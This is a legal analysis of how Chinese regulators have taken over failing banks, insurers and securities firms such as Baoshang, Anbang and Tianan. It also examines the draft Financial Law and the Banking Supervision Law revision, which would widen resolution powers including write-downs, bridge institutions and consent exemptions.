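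They also point out that the banking and insurance laws do not provide for custody, and that Article 17 of the Administrative Compulsion Law forbids agencies to delegate compulsory measures. Their own classification of takeover as a prudential measure weakens this objection, because Article 3 of the Compulsion Law leaves prudential measures in finance to the financial statutes. A takeover group with general management powers can presumably hire a contractor, as long as it keeps the final say.

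The practical objection is stronger. In some firms, the old managers signed off on a decision, the custody group signed off on it again, and the takeover group approved it if necessary. If the decision turned out badly, it was unclear which of them was responsible.

### The two-year limit in practice

Every formal takeover in the table stayed within two years. Baoshang's lasted 18 months. *中銀監及中證監延長「明天系」九間公司接管期限一年*, a July 2021 market report from 阿思達克, records that both regulators extended all nine takeovers of Tomorrow firms to 16 July 2022, the last day of the second year. The CBIRC applied the same limit to the two trust companies, although no legal provision expressly required it to.

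The two Guosheng firms came closest to the recovery the rules describe. The CSRC ended their takeovers on 16 July 2022, and 国盛金控's *关于子公司国盛证券、国盛期货结束接管的公告* (2022) reported that both firms had kept their business licences throughout and were still the company's subsidiaries.

Anbang's takeover also ended on time, but Article 147 of the Insurance Law describes a company that has recovered its ability to operate, and arguably only Anbang's insurance business recovered. That business carried on under a new group, Dajia, while the old group went into liquidation. The Dacheng lawyers note that the law sets no standard for recovery and suggest that one should centre on a return to normal solvency.

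Two years were not enough to resolve Tianan. Its takeover reached the limit in July 2022, but a successor was not in place by then. Shenergy Property Insurance was only set up in Shanghai in January 2024 (Yang, 2024, *Newly Set Up Insurer Shenergy Property to Likely Take Over Gov't-Seized Tian'an*). In June 2024 an NFRA official disclosed that Tianan's assets and liabilities would go to Shenergy and that a bankruptcy declaration would follow. *Fate of Tian'An P&C Insurance finally unveiled* (Asia Insurance Review, 2024), which reported this, still described Tianan as a company whose management regulators had taken over in 2020.

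For almost two years after the limit, Tianan had neither recovered nor gone through bankruptcy. The two-year limit ends the formal takeover but does not require the regulator to bring about either outcome, and no takeover article allows a takeover group to stay on in the meantime. Rectification would have given the regulator a legal basis for supervising the company, but it leaves the firm's own managers in charge. Soon after the Draft Financial Stability Law went out for comment in 2022, the Dacheng lawyers asked whether a firm in this position must go to court, could move down to rectification, or could continue under some other arrangement. They found no answer in the law or the agency rules.

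### Moving the business

In April 2020 Baoshang's business in Inner Mongolia, with its assets and liabilities, began moving to a new lender, Mengshang Bank. The deposit insurance fund became Mengshang's largest shareholder, with 27.5%, according to Caixin's *Resurrected Baoshang Starts Business as Mengshang Bank* (2020). As authority for the transfer, the takeover group could cite its management powers, which include signing contracts for the bank. Those powers cover selling loans and branches fairly easily. Transferring liabilities is harder to justify, because under general Chinese contract law a debtor needs the creditor's consent to transfer a debt, and the takeover articles do not exempt the group from that requirement.

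Few depositors would object to swapping a claim on a failing bank for one on a new bank with state backing, which may be why the gap caused little trouble. A creditor left behind in the old bank has more reason to complain, since assets that might have paid the debt move to the new bank. Su notes that EU law requires an independent valuation when authorities use their resolution powers, and protects creditors from losing more than they would in a liquidation. The Chinese framework that Su reviewed in 2023 had no valuation rule. Without one, a creditor of the old bank cannot easily show that the new bank paid too little.

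The Anbang transfer avoided most of this problem. Dajia Insurance's *Announcement on Reorganization of Anbang Insurance Group* (2019) set out the new group's plan to buy the shares of Anbang's life, pension and asset management companies. A life policyholder would keep the same contract with the same insurer, under a new parent company. Only part of the property insurance business had to move to a new company.

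S&P Ratings China's *天安财险 2015 年资本补充债券无法按期兑付* (2025) describes the authorities' plan for Tianan as "new company plus bankruptcy". The NFRA approved the transfer of the insurance business to Shenergy on condition that the transfer did not harm policyholders or beneficiaries. The legal basis is firmer than for a bank, because Article 138 of the Insurance Law lets the regulator order an insurer with inadequate solvency to transfer insurance business, whether or not the insurer has been taken over.

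### Replacing the shareholders

When regulators took over Anbang, they said it would remain a private company, according to South China Morning Post's *Regulators remove Anbang chairman Wu Xiaohui for ‘economic crimes’, take over conglomerate*. They also planned from the start to change its ownership. *China's financial regulator takes over the country's third largest insurance company* (2018), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, reports that their plan for the next one to two years required new capital and new partners. Later in 2018, the regulator approved the insurance protection fund as a shareholder after the fund had put in more than 60 billion yuan, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The Dacheng lawyers found that the fund still controlled the successor group when they wrote.

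New capital alone cannot explain the fund's 98.23% stake in Anbang. The company's registered capital had reached 61.9 billion yuan by 2014. Chinese company law does not let a company issue shares below face value, so adding about 60 billion yuan would have given the fund roughly half the company at most. Most of the old stakes must therefore have shrunk or disappeared.

The takeover articles do not authorise this. A more plausible basis is the Administrative Licensing Law, which lets an authority withdraw an approval obtained by deception. The Dacheng lawyers describe how Anbang's shareholders used the insurer's own money to pay for increases in its capital. Withdrawing the approvals for those increases would be defensible, because the shareholders had not really paid. This law would not justify removing a shareholder who had paid honestly, and the regulator could use it whether or not it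 had taken over the company.

The sale of New Times Securities, one of the Tomorrow firms, was ordinary, at least in form. In September 2021, during the takeover, its eight largest shareholders offered their combined 98.24% stake on a Beijing exchange, according to Caixin's *Securities Firm Seized Amid Dismantling of Tomorrow Holding Goes on the Block* (2021). That December, the state-owned China Chengtong agreed to pay $2.1 billion for the stake, according to Caixin's *Company Index*. Because the shareholders themselves sold the stake for a price, the sale needed no special takeover power.

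The owners may not have sold freely, because shareholders who cannot vote their shares in a firm that the CSRC is running would find it hard to refuse. The CSRC can also order shareholders to sell if they are responsible for a violation, a measure it lists again in its *证券期货市场监督管理措施实施办法* (2025). Such an order would be a sounder basis for a forced sale than the takeover.

Baoshang's shareholders lost their stakes through bankruptcy. In August 2020 the PBoC announced that the authorities would liquidate the original shareholders' equity and the unprotected claims of creditors in accordance with law, according to Caixin's *China Allows Baoshang Bank to Go Bankrupt in Final Cleanup* (2020). This is the clearest legal route of the three, since bankruptcy law pays shareholders last and an insolvent company normally has nothing left for them. The bankruptcy came after the takeover group had dealt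 with most of the bank.

### Large creditors and bondholders

A takeover does not change a bank's debts, but some of Baoshang's large creditors did not recover everything they were owed. In June 2019, the asset manager Fidelity International described this as China's first defaults on corporate and interbank deposits, with principal lost on large corporate deposits.

The authorities reconciled this with Article 64 by having the creditors sell their claims. Caixin's *Regulators Move to Restructure Troubled Baoshang Bank* (2019) reports that by 7 June 2019, two weeks into the takeover, all the large corporate and interbank clients had transferred their claims to a deposit insurance fund company, which the PBoC had set up on the day of the takeover. In a hypothetical case, if Baoshang owed a company 100 million yuan and the fund company bought the claim for 90 million, Baoshang would still owe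 100 million, now to the fund company. The company would have lost 10 million by agreeing to the sale, but nobody would have written down the debt.

The legal form of this arrangement seems sound as long as creditors could refuse it. A compulsory transfer at a price set by the authorities would have needed a power that the banking laws did not contain. A creditor who refused would have kept a claim on a bank under takeover, with no assurance of payment, and would probably have ended up in the bankruptcy. That put real pressure on creditors to accept, but any creditor of an insolvent company faces similar pressure, and the fund company offered cash early.

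Baoshang did not need new consent from investors to cancel its subordinated bonds. On 13 November 2020, the day after the CBIRC approved its bankruptcy, the bank cancelled all 6.5 billion yuan of its tier-two bonds and about 586 million yuan in unpaid interest. S&P Ratings China's *包商银行二级资本债全额减记凸显资本补充工具的损失吸收功能* (2020) calls this the first complete write-down of a Chinese bank's capital bonds and attributes it to the bonds' own terms. Chinese capital rules require tier-two bonds to include a clause that lets a bank cancel them, or convert them into shares, once the authorities decide that it could not otherwise survive. Because investors had bought the bonds on these terms, cancelling them did not contradict Article 64.

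The write-down wiped out the bondholders' claims while the shareholders, who normally bear losses first, still held their shares. This made little financial difference, because the bank was insolvent and its shares were worth nothing. In a bank with some value left, the order of losses would matter a great deal.

Tianan's bond, due on 30 September 2025, had weaker terms. The company announced that it could not pay because it could not ensure that, after paying, its solvency ratio would stay at 100% or more and it could still pay its other debts. S&P Ratings China considers this consistent with the contract, which allowed deferral and ranked the bondholders behind other creditors but did not provide for a direct write-down. The bondholders therefore kept a claim, although it may be worth very little. The outcome for both bonds depended on their contract terms, and the takeover articles would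 not have let a regulator impose either outcome on holders of an ordinary bond.

### Failing firms that regulators did not take over

Soon after the Baoshang takeover, the PBoC had to deal with another weak lender, Bank of Jinzhou. Feng's Euromoney article *China debt* reports that the PBoC guaranteed the bank's short-term debt. Hengfeng Bank was restructured outside court, which the Dacheng lawyers present as an alternative to bankruptcy. Both courses are consistent with the banking laws, which do not require the regulator to take over a failing bank.

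The reaction to Baoshang is the most likely reason for the caution. Every creditor learns from a takeover notice that the bank is in serious trouble, and after June 2019 creditors knew that they could lose money. Ten days after the takeover, the PBoC assured the public that Baoshang was a one-off and that it had no plans for similar takeovers, according to Caixin's *Central Bank Urges Calm After Taking Control of Baoshang Bank* (2019). A negotiated rescue also avoids the two-year limit on takeovers, and if the shareholders agree to a new investor, nobody has to settle whether a takeover group could have brought one in without their consent.

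The drawback is that similar firms can receive very different treatment. The Dacheng lawyers report that people in the insurance market wondered why regulators had not taken over other companies with serious solvency problems or shareholders who misused company money. The lawyers found no clear standard for starting a takeover, which fits the wide discretion in the statutes.

Official policy has since put more weight on closing insurers that cannot survive. Guidance issued by the State Council's general office in September 2024 says that a high-risk insurer that cannot keep operating should lose its licence and enter bankruptcy liquidation. It makes local Party committees and governments responsible for resolving such insurers, alongside the central regulators. S&P Ratings China expected in *新国十条发布后需关注高风险民营中小保险公司的破产可能* (2024) that some small insurers might go into liquidation, because weak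 private life insurers were finding it harder to attract large new shareholders. Fourteen of the 91 life insurers had not published their solvency reports for the second quarter. Shenergy fits the policy's emphasis on local responsibility because the company that ultimately controls it belongs to the Shanghai government.

### The official defence and the critics

The PBoC defended the Baoshang takeover as an isolated case caused by the controlling shareholder's embezzlement. Fourteen months later, regulators took over nine more firms. None was a bank, so the PBoC was right in a narrow sense, but the cause was less isolated than it had suggested. According to the Dacheng lawyers, the Tomorrow Group controlled both Baoshang and Tianan, which was among the nine, and drained them in much the same way.

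For the 2020 takeovers, the CBIRC's spokesperson promised lawful and market-based solutions, preferably by restructuring the firms' shareholdings. This confirms that the CBIRC regarded a takeover as a first step towards new ownership, whereas the statute describes a period of outside management.

Mengshang Bank's results are the best practical evidence for the official side. Ding and Zhang (2025), in *The Next Step for Deposit Insurance*, treat them as proof that the Baoshang resolution worked. In 2024 the bank made its fourth consecutive annual net profit, 180 million yuan before the expected losses from absorbing 12 village banks, and 1.02% of its loans were bad. The transfer clearly kept a working bank open for its customers. The results are weaker evidence that the authorities handled the losses well, since many of those losses fell on the fund, the large creditors and the old bank's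 bondholders instead of on Mengshang.

The Chinese critics generally accept that regulators had to act. The Dacheng lawyers want a State Council regulation for insurers that would set out the steps of a takeover and what follows it, as the securities regulation already does. Su suspects that such gaps persist because each agency helps to draft the law for its own industry and has reason to protect its powers, while the legislature lacks the specialist knowledge to challenge the details. This theory would explain why the rules stayed scattered, but it explains less well why regulators worked for so long without express powers to transfer a business or write down shares. An agency intent on expanding its authority would presumably have sought those powers much earlier.

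## What would the pending laws change?

Regulators began to seek those powers in October 2020, a few weeks before the CBIRC approved Baoshang's bankruptcy. The PBoC proposed rewriting the Commercial Bank Law, with a new chapter on failing banks that ran from early correction through restructuring and takeover to bankruptcy. The proposal's subject matter is now split among several bills. They would let regulators sell a firm's business, change its owners and cut its debts during a takeover, often without the consent of shareholders or creditors. Neither the proposal nor any of the bills had become law by 5 December 2026.

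### Where the bills stand

| Bill | Steps so far | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Financial Stability Law | Consultation April 2022; first reading December 2022; second reading June 2024 | Awaiting a third reading |
| Revised Banking Supervision Law | First draft December 2025; second reading August 2026 | Awaiting a third reading |
| Draft Financial Law | Consultation from 20 March 2026; first reading 23 June; second reading 2 November | Last day for comments on the second draft |
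| Revised PBoC Law | First reading June 2026 | Before the legislature |
| Revised Commercial Bank Law | PBoC proposal October 2020 | Revision work continuing |

The most recent official account of these bills is *国务院关于金融工作情况的报告* (2026), a report that the PBoC's governor, Pan Gongsheng, gave to the Standing Committee on 3 November on behalf of the State Council. It confirms that the banking revision has completed its second reading and says that work is speeding up on laws including the Financial Stability Law, the Commercial Bank Law and the Insurance Law.

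The Financial Stability Law still appears to be under consideration, although its last reading was in June 2024. Caixin's *金融法二审稿亮相* (2026) reports that the legislative plan for 2026 includes both this bill and the Financial Law. The PBoC's latest stability report, summarised in Li Lijuan's *中国人民银行发布《中国金融稳定报告（2026）》* (2026), also refers to faster work on the stability bill. The Legislation Law allows the legislature's leadership to end the review of a bill that has been shelved for two years over serious disagreements, but there is no sign that it has done so here.

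The Financial Law was the only bill in the table on the agenda for the Standing Committee's session of 2 to 6 November (Li Biao 2026, *金融法草案二次审议稿*). The committee usually meets again in late December, which would be the earliest realistic date for the law's third reading. The banking revision could also return then.

This section discusses articles from the Financial Law's March 2026 text and the banking revision's December 2025 text. Officials have since announced changes to both bills, mostly on other subjects. Xinhua's *China's draft financial law seeks to strengthen protection for consumers, investors* (2026) lists changes to the Financial Law on consumer protection, online marketing, asset management and cross-border business. *China seeks to revise banking regulation law to strengthen consumer protection* (闫, 2026) describes new rules in the banking revision on complaints and on bank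 employees who misappropriate customers' money. Article numbers may have changed, since Caixin reports at least one new article in the Financial Law, on foreign institutions.

Meanwhile, regulators have kept using the existing power. According to the State Council's report, they have taken over Zhongbang Bank, a private bank in Wuhan, as part of the past year's work on small lenders. Neither draft has an article on takeovers already under way when it takes effect. Chinese laws do not normally apply retroactively, so a creditor of a bank already taken over could argue against a write-down based on a power that did not exist when the takeover began.

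### Why officials want two general laws

The Financial Stability Law came first and is narrower. The PBoC's consultation draft of April 2022 dealt with preventing and resolving risk across the whole financial sector. It brought together tools that the bank, insurance and securities rules either lacked or treated separately, including bridge institutions, write-downs and a pause on terminating financial contracts. It also proposed the Financial Stability Guarantee Fund.

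The bill's 2022 text relied on a national coordination mechanism for financial stability, but the Central Financial Commission took over that role in 2023, before the second reading. The *中华人民共和国金融法（草案）* (2026), the draft Financial Law, reflects this change. Article 4 makes a central decision-making and coordinating body responsible for the overall design of financial stability and development, under the Party's centralised leadership.

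The Party's Central Committee called for a Financial Law in July 2024, a month after the Financial Stability Law's second reading. The resulting bill is much broader than the Financial Stability Law. Its 11 chapters cover the central bank, financial firms, products, markets, infrastructure and supervision as well as resolution. Officials describe it as the "1" in a "1+N+X" scheme. Jiemian News (2026) explains in *金融法草案首次审议* that the "N" stands for the laws on banking, insurance, securities and other industries, and the "X" for the remaining financial laws and regulations. All of these must be made consistent with the Financial Law.

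Under this scheme the Financial Law would establish the main powers and principles, and the Financial Stability Law could supply the procedure. Pu Xiaolei's *强化金融监管和风险防控* (2026) reports that the justice minister, He Rong, presented the Financial Law to lawmakers in June as a response to weak supervisory measures and incomplete arrangements for resolving risk. That explains why China needs better rules on resolution, but not why they should be in two laws.

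The best argument for having both laws is that the Financial Law has only seven articles on resolution, too few to settle how to value a failing bank or notify its creditors. But Article 67 of the Financial Law lists 13 resolution measures, several of which the Financial Stability Law also covers. The two laws would have the same rank, so if their conditions for a write-down differed, for example, regulators and creditors would argue about which applied. If the legislature passes the Financial Law first, it would make sense to replace the overlapping powers in the Financial Stability Law with procedural rules.

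### A wider trigger

Article 65 of the draft Financial Law would create a single test for intervening in banks, insurers, securities firms, trust companies and financial holding companies. Regulators could act when a firm's unlawful operation, chaotic governance, out-of-control management or exposure to a major risk endangers or may endanger financial order and the firm's continued operation. They could then promote a restructuring or decide on takeover, custody or revocation.

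The proposed grounds for takeover are considerably wider than the present tests for banks and insurers. Poor governance, the reported reason for the 2020 takeovers of Tomorrow Group insurers, would become one of the listed faults, and the regulator would no longer have to connect it to the insurer's solvency.

The Chinese text joins "endanger continued operation" and "harm financial order" with an enumeration comma, which can mean either "and" or "or". If it means "and", the regulator would have to show both, and trouble at a small, isolated firm might not meet the test.

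Article 65 allows regulators to order a takeover "in accordance with laws and administrative regulations", which can be read in two ways. The first is that Article 65 supplies the grounds for a takeover and the industry laws supply only the procedure. The second is that a bank takeover would still need a credit crisis under the Commercial Bank Law, so Article 65's wider test would have little effect until the legislature amended that law as well. The first reading fits the bill's role as the "1" better. Article 94 also supports it to some extent, because it applies other financial laws to matters that the Financial Law does not cover. A sentence in Article 65 specifying which reading applies could remove the doubt.

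### Early correction

The same article would require regulators to set up a system of mandatory early correction. The regulator would order a weak firm to correct its problems by a deadline, and could combine the order with any of the measures in Article 56. These include:

- limits on business, dividends, pay and major spending
- an order to sell assets or transfer business
- an order to the main shareholders to add capital
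- an order to responsible shareholders to sell their shares or return past dividends
- the recovery of pay from responsible managers

If the firm's corrections are inadequate, the draft requires the authorities to move promptly to resolution. This partly addresses Su's worry about regulators that fail to act, since the present takeover articles never oblige them to. But the draft sets no capital ratio at which the duty begins, so a reluctant regulator could still give a firm a generous deadline or accept weak corrections.

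Article 57 would let the regulator ask a court to enforce an order against shareholders who do not sell their shares or return dividends in time. Under current banking law, the main sanction when a controlling shareholder refuses is a fine on the bank, which may do little to deter the shareholder.

### Who would lead a resolution

Article 66 divides responsibility between the central regulators and the provinces.

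| Type of firm | Who leads |
|---|---|
| National banks; securities, fund and futures firms; central financial enterprises and the financial firms they control | The central financial regulators |
| Small and medium-sized local financial firms, local financial holding companies, and local organisations such as microlenders | The province where the firm is registered, with central guidance |
| Other financial firms that operate nationally, and private fund managers | The province together with the central regulators |

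The PBoC would lead on systemic risk, whatever the type of firm. Article 66 also assigns responsibility for risks at non-financial companies, but this is separate from the power to take over a financial firm.

The division would have changed who led the best-known takeovers, those of Baoshang and Anbang, which central agencies announced and directed. Baoshang was a city bank with a regional licence, so the government of Inner Mongolia would probably have led its resolution, unless the PBoC had treated the case as systemic. Anbang was a private insurer operating nationally, so Beijing's municipal government and the insurance regulator would have handled it jointly.

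Leading a resolution would not always give a province the powers needed to carry it out. Provinces could use the measures in Article 67 directly against microlenders, pawnshops and similar local organisations. To use them against a small bank or a nationwide private insurer, they would need the "guidance or authorisation" of the central regulators, though they could instead ask those regulators to act. Authorisation is a clear enough condition, but guidance could be as little as a meeting or a telephone call, and a shareholder who lost a stake on that basis would have reason to question whether the province had the power.

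Article 64 of the draft revision of the Banking Supervision Law (*中华人民共和国银行业监督管理法(修订草案)*) is stricter than the Financial Law. It would let a province promote a restructuring, recommend that the banking regulator act, or take other measures the regulator has authorised. The Financial Law would do better to require the same authorisation.

There is a reasonable case for involving the provinces, which know the local borrowers, can help recover loans and may have to provide the money. The State Council's report describes a policy of "one plan per province" for small lenders, so Article 66 would partly codify existing practice. But local governments own some of these banks and have borrowed from them through companies they control. A province in that position would be deciding how to divide losses among parties that include itself.

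### The measures in Article 67

The draft Financial Law lists the measures that the authorities may take in a resolution. Besides everything in Article 56, they may:

- appoint a custodian or takeover group to exercise the firm's management powers
- dispose of its assets and liabilities
- suspend, limit or end some or all of its financial transactions
- revoke business licences or close branches
- arrange for another company, or a temporary bridge institution, to take over its business, assets and liabilities
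- pause the early termination of certain financial contracts for up to 48 hours
- write down shares and debts, or convert debts into shares
- force a transfer of shares, if systemic risk threatens
- require the firm to bring assets back from abroad
- require the rest of a systemically important firm's group to support it

The last item is a catch-all for other measures provided for in laws and regulations or approved by the State Council. A takeover is therefore one of many measures, and the regulator could use most of the others without taking over the firm.

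Article 67 would give the authorities express power to create a bridge institution and move liabilities into it. A bridge institution is a temporary company that keeps a failed firm's sound business running until a buyer is found. Mengshang Bank did a similar job for Baoshang's business in Inner Mongolia, although it was meant to be permanent.

#### The 48-hour pause

The pause concerns contracts such as interest-rate swaps, in which two parties exchange payments over several years. Many of these contracts let one party terminate early if regulators take over the other. If all of a bank's counterparties did this at once, the bank would lose its protection against changes in interest rates and might have to pay large sums in a single day.

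Suppose Bank A, the hypothetical lender from earlier, enters a takeover at 9 a.m. on Wednesday 12 May 2027. With a full pause, its counterparties could not terminate their contracts until 9 a.m. on Friday. By then the authorities could have moved the contracts to a bridge institution able to perform them, and the counterparties would have less reason to terminate. A pause that began on a Friday evening would end on Sunday evening, so it would protect the bank only if the authorities finished the transfer by then.

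The draft applies the pause to "qualified financial transactions" but does not define them. It does not require the authorities to move all of a counterparty's contracts together, so they could in theory transfer only the profitable ones. It also does not preserve the right to terminate when the bank misses a payment during the pause. The Financial Stability Board, which sets international standards for resolving financial firms, recommends safeguards on both points. Chinese regulators would give up little by adopting them, and without them foreign banks might charge Chinese counterparties more.

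#### Write-downs and forced transfers

A write-down cancels all or part of a claim, while a conversion turns it into shares. Suppose a bank has assets worth 95 billion yuan and debts of 100 billion. Its shares are worth nothing, and the authorities cancel them. Cancelling 5 billion of debt would make assets and debts equal but leave the bank with no capital. If the authorities also converted 8 billion of the remaining debt into new shares, the bank would have debts of 87 billion and capital of 8 billion, and the creditors whose debt was converted would own it.

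Current Chinese law provides no power to write down a financial firm's debts. Article 67 of the draft would allow a write-down if the firm meets conditions set by the central financial regulators. The draft does not state the conditions, which debts would be written down first or whether any deposits would be exempt. Article 69 puts losses on shareholders first, which would prevent a repeat of Baoshang, where bondholders took losses before shareholders did.

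The condition for a forced transfer of shares is stricter, because the authorities must find during the resolution that the case could cause systemic risk. The shareholder need not be at fault, so even investors who had followed every rule would be covered. The draft does not provide for a price or a valuation.

The condition for a forced transfer is stricter than the one for a write-down, which is odd because a shareholder might receive some money in a forced transfer but would receive nothing for cancelled shares. A regulator that wanted a new owner but could not show systemic risk might therefore write the old shares down to zero and have the firm issue new ones. If the legislature wants the systemic risk condition to really limit changes of ownership, it should apply a similar condition to the full cancellation of shares, or require proof that they are worthless.

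### Acting without consent

Under the most important provision of Article 67, authorities that take any of the listed measures may, "according to rules", be exempted from the legal requirements for approval by the shareholders' meeting and the board, and for the consent of creditors and other third parties. The exemption also covers rules on disclosure and prohibited transactions.

A takeover group would no longer need a shareholders' vote to issue new shares or merge the firm, or a creditor's consent to move a debt to another company. This would resolve the main legal doubts raised by past takeovers.

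There is a strong practical argument for letting regulators override shareholder and creditor rights. Shareholders of an insolvent bank have little to lose by blocking a rescue, and can use their vote to demand payment for worthless shares. Getting consent from thousands of creditors would take months, and depositors might run in the meantime. Without an override, a takeover power would often fail when the regulator most needed it. Other countries also let resolution authorities override these rights.

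The consent rules protect creditors and shareholders. A creditor who can refuse a transfer can insist on knowing whether the new debtor is able to pay, and shareholders who vote on a merger can reject a price that is too low. A law that removes these protections should replace them, usually with an independent valuation and a right to compensation for anyone who does worse than in a liquidation. Chapter 8 of the March draft requires neither. Article 70 lets courts recognise valuations already made in a resolution, but does not require anyone to make one.

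The phrase "according to rules" could mean that the exemption applies only once detailed rules exist, and the Financial Stability Law would be an obvious place for them. It could also mean that regulators write the rules for their own exemption. The first reading is preferable because, under the Legislation Law, only laws can provide for expropriating private property. Cancelling shares or debts without consent comes close to expropriation, though officials would presumably call it an allocation of losses.

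The draft's disclosure exemption sets no limit on how long an announcement can be delayed. A regulator may have good reason to wait a day, because news of a planned transfer could start a run. But with no limit, investors in a listed bank, or in a listed company that owns a brokerage, could go on trading without knowing that the authorities had decided to cancel the shares.

### What the banking revision adds

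The revision of the Banking Supervision Law covers fewer firms but describes in more detail how a takeover works. It would apply to banks and, through Article 3, to trust companies, consumer finance companies, financial holding companies and several others.

#### Six months of rectification

Article 54 requires the regulator to begin early correction when it finds a hidden risk. Article 55 adds rectification, which current banking law lacks. Under rectification, the regulator may send a team to monitor a bank's operations and management if the bank's business is deteriorating or its governance is seriously disordered. It must inform the provincial government and the PBoC at the same time.

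The rectification ends if the bank recovers. If the bank cannot readily return to normal within six months of the team's arrival, the regulator must choose between restructuring, takeover, revocation and an application for bankruptcy. If the NFRA sent a team into Bank A on 1 June 2027, it would have to make that choice around the beginning of December.

The deadline is a useful check on delay, probably the clearest in either bill. But it applies only after the regulator has sent a team, which the regulator "may" do but is not required to. A regulator that preferred to wait could leave a bank in early correction, where the regulator sets the deadline itself. Rectification is also not a condition of takeover, so the regulator could still take over a bank at once if there were a run on it.

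Article 56 keeps the old credit-crisis trigger for a takeover and still does not define what counts as a credit crisis. It would apply alongside the broader test in the Financial Law, so a bank with chaotic governance but no sign of a credit crisis might qualify for a takeover under that law but not under Article 56.

#### The takeover group and the regulator

Article 58 gives the takeover group the bank's management powers from the day the takeover begins, and lists its duties. The group must:

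- take possession of the bank's property, seals, accounts and documents
- represent the bank in lawsuits and arbitration
- check the bank's property, and preserve and recover its assets
- propose takeover measures to the regulator
- perform any other duties set by laws and regulations

The group may also entrust another bank with some or all of the business. This would give custody the express legal basis it lacks in the banking laws.

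Article 59 gives the regulator the stronger measures. During a takeover, the regulator could stop or call in loans to responsible shareholders and their related parties, dispose of the bank's assets, liabilities and business, and close branches. It could also write down shares and debts or convert debts into shares "according to rules", and arrange for another company to take on the business.

Under the draft, the group runs the bank and makes proposals, while the regulator makes the decisions that change other people's rights. This separation is one of the draft's better features because someone who objects to a transfer would know which body approved it.

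The banking revision's article on takeover measures does not mention the shareholders' meeting or creditors' consent. Unless the Financial Law's exemption is also in force, shareholders could still argue that the bank needs their vote to issue new shares. The revision also omits the securities regulation's duties of diligence and loyalty, its ban on group members with an interest in the outcome, and its complaints procedure. These rules are already in a State Council regulation, so adding them to the bill would not be difficult.

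#### When the takeover ends

A bank that recovers would leave the takeover. If it cannot readily recover, or the takeover's term expires, Article 59 would require the regulator to take a measure "such as" revocation or to apply for bankruptcy. A bank could no longer be left unresolved after its takeover, as Tianan was, although the article would not have applied to Tianan, which was an insurer. The article does not state what authority the takeover group has while the regulator prepares the next step, and it allows measures other than the two it names.

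The revision sets no time limit on takeovers. Banks would still be subject to the two-year limit in the Commercial Bank Law. Trust companies have no equivalent limit, so for them Article 59 refers to the expiry of a term that no law requires the regulator to set.

#### Shareholders and managers

Article 51 would let the regulator order responsible shareholders and the people who actually control a bank to sell their shares or give up control. The present law refers to controlling shareholders, which makes it harder to reach an owner who hides behind nominees, as the Tomorrow Group's controllers did. A shareholder or controller who refused would be fined one to ten times any unlawful gains, or 500,000 to 5 million yuan if there were none or they came to less than 500,000 yuan. Even a 5 million yuan fine is small for someone with a stake worth billions, and the court enforcement in the Financial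 Law is likely to be more effective.

Article 63 of the revision would widen the regulator's powers over individuals. Currently, the regulator can order staff to perform their duties, seek exit bans or request property freezes only after a takeover, restructuring or closure has begun. The revision would allow these measures whenever a bank faces a major risk. It would also extend the exit bans and property freezes to shareholders, controllers and others suspected of breaking the law.

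### Which gaps would close

The table compares the drafts with the main gaps in the laws in force.

| Gap in present law | Draft Financial Law | Banking revision |
|---|---|---|
| Vague grounds for takeover | Adds governance and loss of control, in general terms | Keeps "credit crisis" without a definition |
| No duty to act early | Mandatory early correction, no fixed threshold | Early correction, then a six-month limit on rectification |
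| Few listed powers for a bank's takeover group | Management powers only | Specific duties, and custody by another bank |
| Shareholders may have to approve new capital or a merger | Exemption from approval | Not addressed |
| Creditors may have to consent to a transfer of debts | Exemption from consent | Transfer allowed, consent not addressed |
| No power to write down shares or debts | Allowed on conditions that regulators set | Allowed "according to rules" |
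| Shareholders can ignore an order to sell | Court enforcement; forced transfer in systemic cases | Fines on the shareholder |
| No required step when a takeover expires | Not addressed | Closure, bankruptcy or a similar measure |
| No required valuation | Not addressed | Not addressed |

The two drafts work best together for banks, because the Financial Law has the stronger powers and the banking revision has more of the procedure. The powers would also apply to insurers, but the procedure would not, so a takeover group at an insurer would still have no list of duties until the legislature revises the Insurance Law. The Dacheng lawyers' request for detailed State Council rules on insurers would remain relevant after both bills passed.

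Financial groups would benefit from the common trigger and toolkit, and Article 3 of the banking revision would extend the NFRA's takeover power to financial holding companies. But a group with a bank and a brokerage would still have two regulators, and neither draft provides for a single takeover decision covering the whole group.

Passing the banking revision before a new Commercial Bank Law would create a direct conflict. Article 64 of the current Commercial Bank Law provides that a takeover leaves a bank's debts and claims unchanged, while Article 59 of the revision would allow the regulator to write down those debts. The two laws would have the same rank. Under the Legislation Law, a newer rule generally prevails over an older one and a special rule over a general one, but some conflicts between a new general rule and an old special one go to the Standing Committee. Regulators would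 have a good argument that the write-down power prevails because it is newer and more specific. Creditors facing billions in losses would have strong reason to dispute that. The legislature could avoid the problem by amending Article 64 at the same time.

### Criticism and the drafters' response

The public consultation on the Financial Law's first-reading draft ran from 26 June to 25 July 2026 and drew 1,127 comments in 212 submissions. According to Li Biao, Huang Haihua, the legislature's spokesperson, named stronger resolution of small local institutions as one of the main themes. Huang said the second draft had adopted some of the comments, but none of the four main changes announced for it concerned resolution. Commenters who wanted more action on local banks may have been satisfied with Article 66, though that article is clearer about who leads a resolution than about who can make the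 difficult decisions.

Liu Feng, a Caixin columnist, made eight suggestions in April and then compared the first- and second-reading drafts line by line. In *职能边界与利益冲突治理* (2026), Liu finds several useful fixes to how the law would work in practice but no change to its chapter structure. The second-reading draft did not address two of Liu's most basic suggestions, which were to draw a boundary between managing the financial system and supervising the firms in it, and to define conflicts of interest systematically and require officials who have one to step aside.

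Both omissions would matter in a takeover. An agency responsible for developing the financial sector may hesitate to close a large firm, or may push a healthy bank to absorb a weak one. Su has a similar concern about who holds the power to resolve a firm. A regulator that licensed a bank, approved its shareholders and supervised it for years must admit some failure of its own before it can begin a resolution. Under the drafts, the same regulator would generally decide whether early correction had worked, whether to take over the firm and whether to write down its debts.

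Giving the power to a separate body would reduce that conflict but lose time, because the new body would have to learn about the bank during a crisis. The drafts rely on coordination instead. Other agencies learn of a rectification when it begins, the PBoC leads on systemic risk, and the central coordinating body ranks above them all. This may prevent one agency from hiding a problem, but the drafts do not require any agency to publish its reasons for waiting. A less disruptive reform would keep the power with the regulators and require a second agency, such as the PBoC, to review any decision to extend early correction beyond a fixed period.

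The banking revision may loosen a rule on conflicts of interest. The present law forbids the regulator's staff to hold posts in financial firms. Article 11 of the draft would forbid them to do so "in violation of relevant rules", while extending the ban to other profit-making organisations. The change could be meant to allow officials to head takeover groups, as He Xiaofeng did at Anbang, since such an official arguably holds a post in the firm. It would be safer to state that exception expressly and to bar anyone with a personal interest in the firm or its buyers from joining a takeover group.

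## Who pays for a takeover, and in what order?

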